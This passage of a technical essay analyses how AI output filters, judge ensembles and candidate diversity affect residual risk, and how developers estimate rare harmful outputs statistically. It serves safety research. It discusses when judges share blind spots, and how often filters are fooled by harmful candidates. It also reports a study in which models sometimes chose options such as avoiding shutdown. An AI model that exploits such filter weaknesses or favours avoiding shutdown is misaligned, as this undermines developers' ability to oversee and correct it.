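Errors overlap most when a model checks its own work. When Agrawal and colleagues had the small models check their own work with the same instructions as the large checker, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH-500. The large checker had raised accuracy by 5.0 and 5.9 points. On GSM8K, the self-checkers passed correct answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 47.5 times for the large checker. The large checker was both stronger and from a different family, so the experiment can't separate the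 effects of strength and family.

### When a majority of judges lowers precision

Judges that vote can share errors in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine leading models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then k judges are worth about

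k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. However many judges of this kind a developer adds, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a judge with downloadable weights. By the formula above, such a pair is worth 1.9 independent judges, while a pair of leading models from different providers is worth 1.4. However, the downloadable judges were less accurate individually.

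Adding judges can even make a filter worse. Suppose a candidate passes if most of k judges accept it, and the system picks at random among the passing candidates in a large pool. Iyengar proves that the majority lowers precision (the share of passing answers that are correct) compared with a single judge if

miss rate with k judges / miss rate with one judge > pass rate with k judges / pass rate with one judge

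Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges believe. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of convincing any one judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single judge misses 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel misses 60%, because 60% of them convince most judges. If 40% of candidates are correct and both the single judge and the panel accept 90% of those, precision falls from 56% with the single judge to 50% with the panel. If instead each judge has a 60% chance of accepting each correct answer, a very large panel accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

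Iyengar tested the condition for lower precision with the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at their average miss rate of 51%. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine random calls multiplied the miss rate by 1.052 and the pass rate by 1.026, so the condition held overall. Final accuracy changed only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the majority vote cut the miss rate by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

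### Combining different weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining filters. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

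| Selection from 100 answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote over the answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver estimates the verifiers' weights using labels for only about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate the share of answers that are correct. It turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote and drops the poor verifiers. If two verifiers err independently, their accuracies and the share of correct answers determine how often both vote yes. With enough pairs of verifiers, Weaver can therefore estimate the accuracies from the rates of agreement. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

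This calculation assumes that the verifiers are independent, which the studies of judges contradict. Verifiers that share a blind spot often agree, so the program can overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. But the large gain shows that different verifiers can add useful information despite some overlap, if the system weights them well.

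The gain may not carry over to other candidates. Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but selecting candidates by Weaver's score gave only about 43% in Iyengar's analysis of 646 GPQA questions. That analysis used more questions, an older Llama model and smaller pools of candidates, and it is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

### When odd candidates are easier to catch

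Some unusual candidates are easier to catch than ordinary ones because they look odd. Zhou and colleagues found that one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker generators made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

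The researchers didn't widen any model's distribution, but their explanation suggests the method of widening matters. A high temperature may add garbled solutions that most checkers reject, while a prompt that asks for a different approach may add coherent solutions with a hidden flaw. If the filter in the first example missed only 1% of unfamiliar harmful candidates instead of 40%, widening would lower its miss rate from 1.95% to 1.5%. The number of harmful candidates that pass would still rise, from about 2 to 3 per 100,000, because widening doubles the number of harmful candidates.

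Blocking candidates because they are unfamiliar is not enough, however. A filter that blocks 99% of unfamiliar candidates, good and harmful alike, misses only 1% of the unfamiliar harmful ones. But among the unfamiliar candidates that pass, the proportion of harmful ones is the same as before filtering. The filter has removed most of the added variety, including good candidates that the developer wanted.

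The effect of unusual candidates on safety depends on whether the filter can tell good ones from bad ones. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some errors break a rule of grammar, arithmetic or a written specification, while others take as much expertise to spot as it would take to produce the right answer. It also points out that, for any filter, the share of good candidates passed minus the share of bad candidates passed can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference, across all possible sets of candidates, between the probability that a good candidate falls in the set and the probability that a bad one does. The limit depends on what the filter can observe. In the logout example, fixes A and D give identical test results, so a filter that uses only those results can't separate them.

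Checking the requirement directly can help a filter catch bad candidates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) added checks one at a time to a program that grades tool calls, which are a model's requests to run other software. When the program checked only for the right field names, it missed 87.4% of 500 wrong calls. Adding checks on the tool's name, the arguments, and extra or duplicate fields reduced this to 12.4%, and requiring an exact match reduced it to zero. But a developer can require an exact match only if they know the right answer in advance.

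General rules can work on unfamiliar cases without known correct answers. A safety margin, for example, applies just as well on a road that self-driving software has never seen. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) added a guard with fixed safety margins to such software. The guard lowered a combined driving score by 2.5% in familiar conditions but helped in unfamiliar ones.

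For the logout fixes, the equivalent is a test that logs out and then tries the old session token. This test would block fix D and any other fix that leaves the session open, no matter how strange its code is. It would still pass a fix that ends the session properly but also deletes the user's files.

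## When diversity lowers risk

The argument that variety makes a system safer has three premises: the candidate the system would otherwise use is often bad, dissimilar candidates don't all fail together, and a filter with several candidates to choose from usually picks a safe one. If all three hold, a varied pool has a lower residual risk than a uniform one. A fair comparison uses pools of the same size with the same share of harmful candidates, so that they differ only in variety.

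### All harmful or at least one harmful

Suppose a system generates eight candidates, each with a 50% chance of being harmful. If all eight are copies of a single draw, they are all harmful 50% of the time, compared with 0.4% (0.5 to the eighth power) if they are independent. If each candidate's chance of being harmful is instead 0.1%, eight independent candidates are almost never all harmful, but independence raises the chance that at least one is harmful from 0.1% to 0.8%.

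| Harm share | Eight candidates | All harmful | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Identical | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Independent | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | Identical | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | Independent | practically 0 | 0.8% |

A reliable filter picks a safe candidate whenever there is one, so it fails only when all eight are harmful. It therefore does better with independent candidates at any harm share. A filter that is fooled by harmful candidates can fail when only one of the eight is harmful, so it does worse with independent candidates.

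Most filters fall between these extremes. The best-of-N filter described earlier, for example, gives the highest score to harmful candidates that fool it and the lowest score to other harmful candidates.

| Harm share | Residual risk, identical | Independent, 5% of harmful candidates fool the filter | Independent, 20% fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.16% |

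Whether variety lowers risk depends mostly on how often harmful candidates fool the filter. With eight candidates, variety helps if fewer than about 17% of harmful candidates get through when the harm share is 50%, or fewer than 12.5% (one in eight) when harm is rare. The harm share has more influence on the size of the effect than on its direction. With the better filter, variety prevents harm on 31 tasks in 100 in the first row and on 6 in 10,000 in the second.

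Experiments have linked diversity to both lower and higher risk. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (ICML 2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that systems choosing among more uniform pools gave more unsafe output. However, the experiments also pushed the pools towards harmful content, and a higher share of harmful candidates could produce the same result alone. With eight independent candidates and a reliable filter, raising that share from 50% to 80% raises the residual risk from 0.4% to 17%. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that where unsafe answers are rare, more numerous and more varied samples raise the chance that at least one is unsafe.

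### How often the default is insecure

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three premises for computer code. Eleven open models each wrote six programs for each of 899 tasks. Every task had one set of tests for whether the program worked and another for whether it was secure. A program can work without being secure. For example, it might scramble passwords with a standard function before storing them but leave out the salt, a random value that makes two identical passwords look different in storage. Without the salt, stolen passwords are much easier to crack.

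Depending on the model, 24–60% of the working programs failed the security tests, so the default candidate from these models is often bad. This is less true of stronger models. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, 6% of working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, compared with 31% and 34% for two coding agents built on small models.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. The task accounted for 57% of the variance in whether a working program was secure, and the choice of model for only 6%. Some security tests check for a requirement that isn't in the prompt, and more candidates from the same prompt are unlikely to meet it.

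### Candidates that fail together

In the same study, for 86% of the insecure working programs, all the other programs the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature were also insecure. Overall, 37% of working programs were insecure, so if insecurity were distributed at random, two other programs would both be insecure only 14% of the time.

Drawing more candidates from one model therefore rarely let a filter choose between a secure and an insecure working program. Only 1,305 of the roughly 9,900 combinations of open model and task (13%) produced both kinds among the six attempts.

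Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *N-version programming* runs several separately written versions of a program and combines their outputs, on the theory that different programmers make different mistakes. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), versions in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason to expect this. Programmers with the same training and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures aren't independent.

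Programs written by language models follow the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three versions achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. For groups built from a single model, the figure was below 30%, so using different models does add some useful variety.

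Shared mistakes do the most damage when the filter is a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but a majority vote over all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could outvote the right one.

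### Picking the secure program

Rahman and colleagues used the 1,305 mixed pools to test whether a filter tends to select safe candidates. Their filter has a 32-billion-parameter model read each finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once with instructions to review its style. Each time, the filter measures the probability that the model would copy each token unchanged. A statement is suspect if the model would copy it in the style review but rewrite it in the security review. The system compares the most suspect statement from each program and uses the program where that statement is least suspect.

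| Filter | Secure program picked from a mixed pool |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 54% |
| Fewest warnings from code-scanning tools | 56% |
| Generator's most confident program | 65% |
| Comparison of the two reviews | 74% |
| Asking the same model "is this vulnerable?" | 74% |

The premise holds for the better filters, though they still pick an insecure program about a quarter of the time. A yes-or-no question works as well as the more elaborate method, though the latter also points to the suspect line. *SecCodePRM* (2026) likewise found that a reward model trained on code security picked programs that were both correct and secure more often than ranking by probability did.

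The filter picked a secure program in 86% of the pools that had exactly one insecure program. A random pick from six programs, one of them insecure, would be secure 83% of the time. The pools included only working programs, so many had fewer than six, and the filter's advantage over chance was probably larger than three percentage points. Still, a high success rate in such pools is weak evidence that a filter can detect insecure programs.

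Some filters did not benefit from variety. When the smallest model reviewed its own programs in the same way, it picked a secure one in 50% of mixed pools, compared with 56% for a random pick. With 104 pools, that difference could be chance, but the result is not evidence that the filter helped.

Mixed pools are rare, which also limits the total benefit. The best filter raised the share of secure picks by about 20 percentage points, but only in the 13% of model-task combinations with mixed pools. Across all combinations, the improvement was less than 3 points. A better filter could at most roughly double that, so a developer with these models would gain more from making the candidates fail on different tasks.

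### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

A filter that chooses among varied candidates can replace a bad default with a good candidate or a good default with a bad one. Hu counted both kinds of change in a study where every filter chose from the same five programs for each task, with the first program as the default. The first program was right in 2,089 of 2,888 runs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In 339 runs it was wrong but at least one other program was right, and in the remaining 460 all five were wrong.

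| Filter | Wrong defaults fixed | Right defaults spoiled | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests supplied with the task | 235 | 0 | 8.1 points |
| Model from the generator's family | 199 | 98 | 3.5 points |
| Tests that the generator wrote | 80 | 2 | 2.7 points |
| Smaller model from another family | 175 | 118 | 2.0 points |

Selecting programs with the public tests captured 69% of the gain available from variety and never replaced a correct default with a wrong program. This is close to a best case, because Hu couldn't rule out overlap between the public tests and the official ones that decided which programs were correct. A judging model from the same family as the generator fixed 59% of the fixable cases but replaced 4.7% of the correct defaults with wrong programs. Because correct defaults were six times as common as fixable cases, these losses cancelled half of the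 benefit.

The generator's own tests were less accurate but almost never replaced a correct program with a wrong one, mainly because the system kept the first program unless a candidate passed them, and one did on only 36% of runs. The tests had a smaller net gain than the judging model, but net gain counts a spoiled answer and a fixed one equally. A developer who considers a new failure even 25% worse than an old one should prefer the tests. That view is reasonable in safety work because the filter itself causes the new failures. However, Hu measured only whether programs were correct, not whether they were dangerous.

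Choosing among candidates lowered accuracy when the pools had little variety. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where most pools held five identical answers, only 18 of 594 runs were fixable. The judging model fixed 5 of them and replaced 15 right answers with wrong ones. It would have had to fix 15 of the 18 to break even.

### Adding a second model

If one model's candidates fail on the same tasks, a developer can generate some candidates with another model. The second model helps only if it succeeds on tasks where the first fails, which its average success rate predicts poorly. Suppose half of all tasks are interface bugs and half are database bugs. Per attempt, model A fixes 80% of interface bugs and 5% of database bugs. Model B fixes 5% of interface bugs and 30% of database bugs, and model C fixes 90% and 4%, respectively.

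| Eight attempts | Average success per attempt | Interface bugs with a correct fix | Database bugs with a correct fix | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 42.5% | 100% | 34% | 67% |
| Four from A, four from B | 30% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Four from A, four from C | 45% | 100% | 31% | 65% |

Adding B raises coverage by 23 points, even though B is the worst model on average. Adding C, the best on average, lowers coverage because eight attempts by A already solve nearly every interface bug.

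Iyengar proves the general rule. Let p and r be the chances that the first and second models solve a given task in one attempt. Moving some of the N attempts from the first model to the second can raise coverage exactly when

average of w × log(1 − r) < average of w × log(1 − p), with w = (1 − p)^N

The weight w is the chance that the first model fails all N times, so tasks it would solve anyway hardly count.

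Real models are often more like A and C than A and B. On 38 of the 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, whose solve rates have a correlation of 0.80, each succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing them raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

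When models fail on the same tasks, fewer pools contain harmful candidates, but those pools have no safe candidate to pick. Suppose two models each give only harmful candidates on 1% of tasks and only safe ones on the rest, and each supplies half the candidates in every pool. If they fail on the same tasks, 1% of pools are entirely harmful and the rest are safe. If they fail on different tasks, 2% of pools are half harmful. A filter that always picks a safe candidate when one is available then cuts the risk from 1% to zero, while a filter that always picks a harmful one doubles it to 2%. Mixing models that fail on different tasks therefore reduces the risk if the filter picks a safe candidate from the half-harmful pools more than half the time.

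Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, measured how much the choice of partner matters when models are combined. Ten small open models tried to fix 525 bugs from real Java projects. The best model fixed 112, and 205 were fixed by at least one of the ten. But when the researchers paired the models and took an equal number of proposed fixes from each, 17 of the 45 pairs fixed fewer bugs than their better member did alone. The worst pair fixed 15 fewer than its better member, and the best pair fixed 22 more.

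Adding more distinct models has diminishing returns. *You're Hired* (2026) describes a test in which various methods selected a team of four from a pool of 32 models, which could include duplicates. Replacing duplicates with distinct models improved the results of several methods at first, but the gains levelled off. When all 32 models were different, some methods did worse, possibly because the selection then included weak ones.

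A developer can look for models that fail differently without testing every combination. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two answers share structural patterns if they compress much better together than apart. After correcting for answer length and the characters used, the researchers chose groups of five models whose answers shared few such patterns. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 benchmark questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

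Differences in meaning predicted shared errors less well. When the researchers held this structural difference fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning shared no fewer errors. A pool can therefore look varied to a reader, or to a program that compares embeddings, even when every candidate in it is wrong.

### Agreement between models as a filter

A system can also use several models to lower risk by rejecting answers that only one of them would give. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to do this with k models when the developer believes that at least s of them are safe. The system picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then looks up the probability that every model gives to that answer, and accepts the answer with probability

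average of the s lowest probabilities ÷ average of all k probabilities

If the system rejects the answer, it tries again, and after a set number of rounds it gives no answer.

A developer might have three models and believe that two of them are safe. If all three give an answer the same probability, the system always accepts it. If one gives it 10% and the other two give it 0.1% each, the system accepts it about 3% of the time. If the other two give it no chance, the system never accepts it. The method keeps the system's risk comparable to that of the safest s models (here, s = 2), even though the developer doesn't know which those are. This design uses variety among the models to expose an unsafe one, but the filter removes most of the variety from the output.

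*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) states the principle as "responses supported by more models carry lower risk". This is plausible if harm comes from one faulty or tampered model, but much less so for mistakes that models share. In the Java experiment, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also compared ways to choose ten fixes from the 100 that the ten models had written for each bug. When they chose the ten with the highest code similarity to the rest, only 25 bugs had a fix among the ten that passed the tests. The number rose to 97 when they took one fix from each model, and to 164 when they chose ten that differed from one another.

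This comparison favours variety because a shortlist counted as a success if any of its ten fixes passed the tests, even if the other nine failed. A system that has to use one fix without reliable tests would do worse with the varied shortlist than these figures suggest.

### When no candidate is safe

When a pool has no safe candidate, the risk depends on what the system does after the filter rejects every candidate. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote small programs for checking permissions. Each pool contained the program currently in use and two new versions. If none passed the tests, one rule kept the current program running even though it had just failed. Over 432 pools, this rule left an unsafe program in use 14 times, while going back to the original program, which was correct, never did.

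Going back to the old program is safe only if it still meets the requirements. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how permissions worked, and some programs that had passed all the earlier tests became unsafe. They recommend also testing the fallback under the current rules, and pausing the system if nothing passes. For the logout test, the equivalent is to leave the code unchanged and tell the developer that no fix passed. The test would stay flaky, but no new security hole would reach users.

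## Estimating rare dangerous candidates from samples

Every formula for residual risk includes a harm share, which a developer has to estimate by drawing candidates and checking them. A few hundred draws are enough if dangerous candidates are common. If they are rare, the developer will probably find none and then has to work out how common they could still be.

### What a clean test rules out

If a share p of candidates is harmful, N independent draws include at least one harmful candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in the coverage formula. When p is 0.1%, 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including a harmful candidate, so a test of that size misses the problem more than a third of the time.

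To turn a clean result into a bound, the developer looks for the harm share at which such a result would be unlikely, usually 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

This is the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean draws, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm share is below about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the share were 0.1% or more, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. A developer who tests 20 generators that all have a harm share of 0.1% should expect about one to pass. If the test finds one harmful candidate, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, or 0.16% for 3,000 draws.

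*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. The first three rows of the table use test-set sizes from the paper, and 2,100 is the largest it reviewed.

| Clean draws | Upper bound on the harm share | Chance of a clean test if the share is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

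If 0.1% of candidates were harmful, a million candidates would still include 1,000 harmful ones. Ruling out a harmful share of one in a million takes 3 million sampled candidates with no harmful ones among them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that even a behaviour that rare can occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model.

Selection weakens the bound further, because best-of-64 can multiply the harm share by up to 64. To show from the harm share alone that the residual risk is below 0.1%, the developer would need 192,000 clean candidates. Running the whole system on 3,000 tasks generates the same number but requires checking only the 3,000 that the system uses, and the result reflects what the filter catches. This second test is better unless the developer expects to change the filter.

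Published zeros are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. One result covered repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks that the model attempted 30 times each. A "0%" reported without the number of trials may also be rounded.

### Failures spread evenly or concentrated

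The rule of three assumes independent draws, but several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If an average of 0.1% of candidates are harmful across prompts, every prompt might produce a harmful candidate once in 1,000 draws, or one prompt in 1,000 might produce only harmful candidates while the rest produce none.

| Test | Chance of finding a failure, spread evenly | Chance, concentrated |
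|---|---|---|
| 1,000 draws on one random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 draws on each of 10 random prompts | 63% | 1% |
| One draw on each of 1,000 random prompts | 63% | 63% |

One draw per prompt is the safest way to estimate the average failure rate, but it can't show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread evenly, and the two cases call for different remedies. If failures are concentrated, drawing again doesn't help a user with a bad prompt, although the developer may be able to find the prompt and fix it. If failures are spread evenly, every large pool is at risk, and a pool of 64 candidates contains a harmful one on 6.2% of tasks, compared with 0.1% in the concentrated case. As with coverage, applying the formula to an average rate gives too high a figure when failures are concentrated.

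Real failures fall between these extremes. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, three times each. On average, 14.4% of the answers failed. If every prompt had failed at that rate, about 63% of the sets of three answers would have had no failures, but 82% had none. When Broadwater drew more answers, some prompts that had no failures in the first three failed intermittently, and the estimated failure rate for most prompts stabilized only after 20 to 50 draws.

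Sampling thousands of answers reveals much rarer failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. For each request, they compared a single answer, made by taking the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
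|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the first column, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and Phi-4 looks about as safe. In the second column, Phi-4 looks much safer than the other two.

Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the real one, each appearance counts as one hundredth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws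 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could test how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability for similarly worded prompts.

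### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A prompt can carry a measurable risk even if its first answer is harmless. Its *elicitation probability* is the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If the developer measures this for 1,000 prompts, they can use the trend in the highest values to estimate how the risk grows with a larger number of prompts.

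They extrapolate an extreme quantile, Q(n), which is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For example, the top 1% of prompts exceed Q(100), and the top 0.001% exceed Q(100,000). The highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts should be roughly Q(n).

To make the forecast, the developer first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. The developer then takes the ten highest scores, notes what share of the test prompts scores above each one, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score. The line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, and reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

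The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. For the original probabilities, this means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

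For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Under the forecast's assumption, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
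| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured values. If the second measurement had been 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 49. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but the researchers acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

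### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 subjects about which a model should withhold information. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results of simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

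They forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of prompts above a chosen danger level, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
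| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny, and a developer can tolerate confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion.

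For safety, the direction of the error matters more. The Gumbel method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and its underestimates were smaller. Its estimates tend to be cautious, but a developer who treats one as an upper limit will still be wrong about one time in three.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without drawing any answers. Angell and colleagues object that a model can give the same forbidden information in many other words. Jones and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale word anywhere in each answer. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted whether some prompt would pass an elicitation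 probability of 50%.

The researchers also forecast behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a model 100,000 different descriptions of its job and personality and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it would do.

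Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast for unseen prompts, and it also worked well. However, they split the 25 versions of each request at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so for almost every "unseen" prompt, the test included other versions of the same request.

### Widening the distribution after the test

Both forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they studied only a change in the number of prompts. They also kept each generator fixed, and an elicitation probability depends on both the generator and the prompt. If a developer raises the temperature, adds a second model or asks for unconventional answers after testing, the forecast applies only to the system as it was tested.

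Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat each tail probability as a property of a model together with a stated distribution of prompts. They measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution. *Red-teaming*, a deliberate search for failures, shifts the prompts towards those that cause trouble, so it shows where a model fails but doesn't measure a harm share.

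Repeating the original test on the widened system may not be enough either. Suppose the change makes one prompt in 10,000 produce a harmful candidate half the time and doesn't affect the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 9.5% chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't include one, the top ten prompts, whose trend the forecast is based on, won't show the new kind of failure. The forecast in the earlier example would then stay at 1 in 180 for 10,000 prompts, when the true figure is about 1 in 2.

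A developer also can't reliably estimate the new harm share by reweighting the old results, as in importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem as under-coverage. If the sampled distribution rarely produces some of the failures that matter, the few that do appear get very large weights. For example, a harmful candidate might have a probability of one in a million before widening and one in 1,000 after. In 3,000 draws from the narrow distribution, it has a 0.3% chance of appearing. If it appears once, it counts as 1,000 candidates and the estimate is 33%. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is zero. Over many such tests the estimates average to the correct 0.1%, but any single estimate is badly wrong.

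If the developer widens the range only by adding a new source of candidates, they can keep the old result and test the new source separately. Suppose 90% of candidates still come from a generator that produced nothing harmful in 3,000 draws, and 10% come from a new prompt that produced nothing harmful in 300. The 95% upper bounds on their rates of harmful candidates are 0.1% and 1%, so the bound for the mixture is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%. Confidence in this combined bound is only about 90%, because either of the separate bounds could be wrong. Changing the temperature alters the probability of every candidate, so the developer can't reuse the old result in that case.

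For a new generator, the most direct method is to run it on real prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with the new model replacing the old one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates it saw after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly 10. Most of the large errors came from imperfect simulation, such as web searches that no longer return the same results, and fewer came from changes in what users asked. This suggests that ordinary changes in prompts needn't make an estimate badly wrong. However, the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which still require forecasts or a targeted search.

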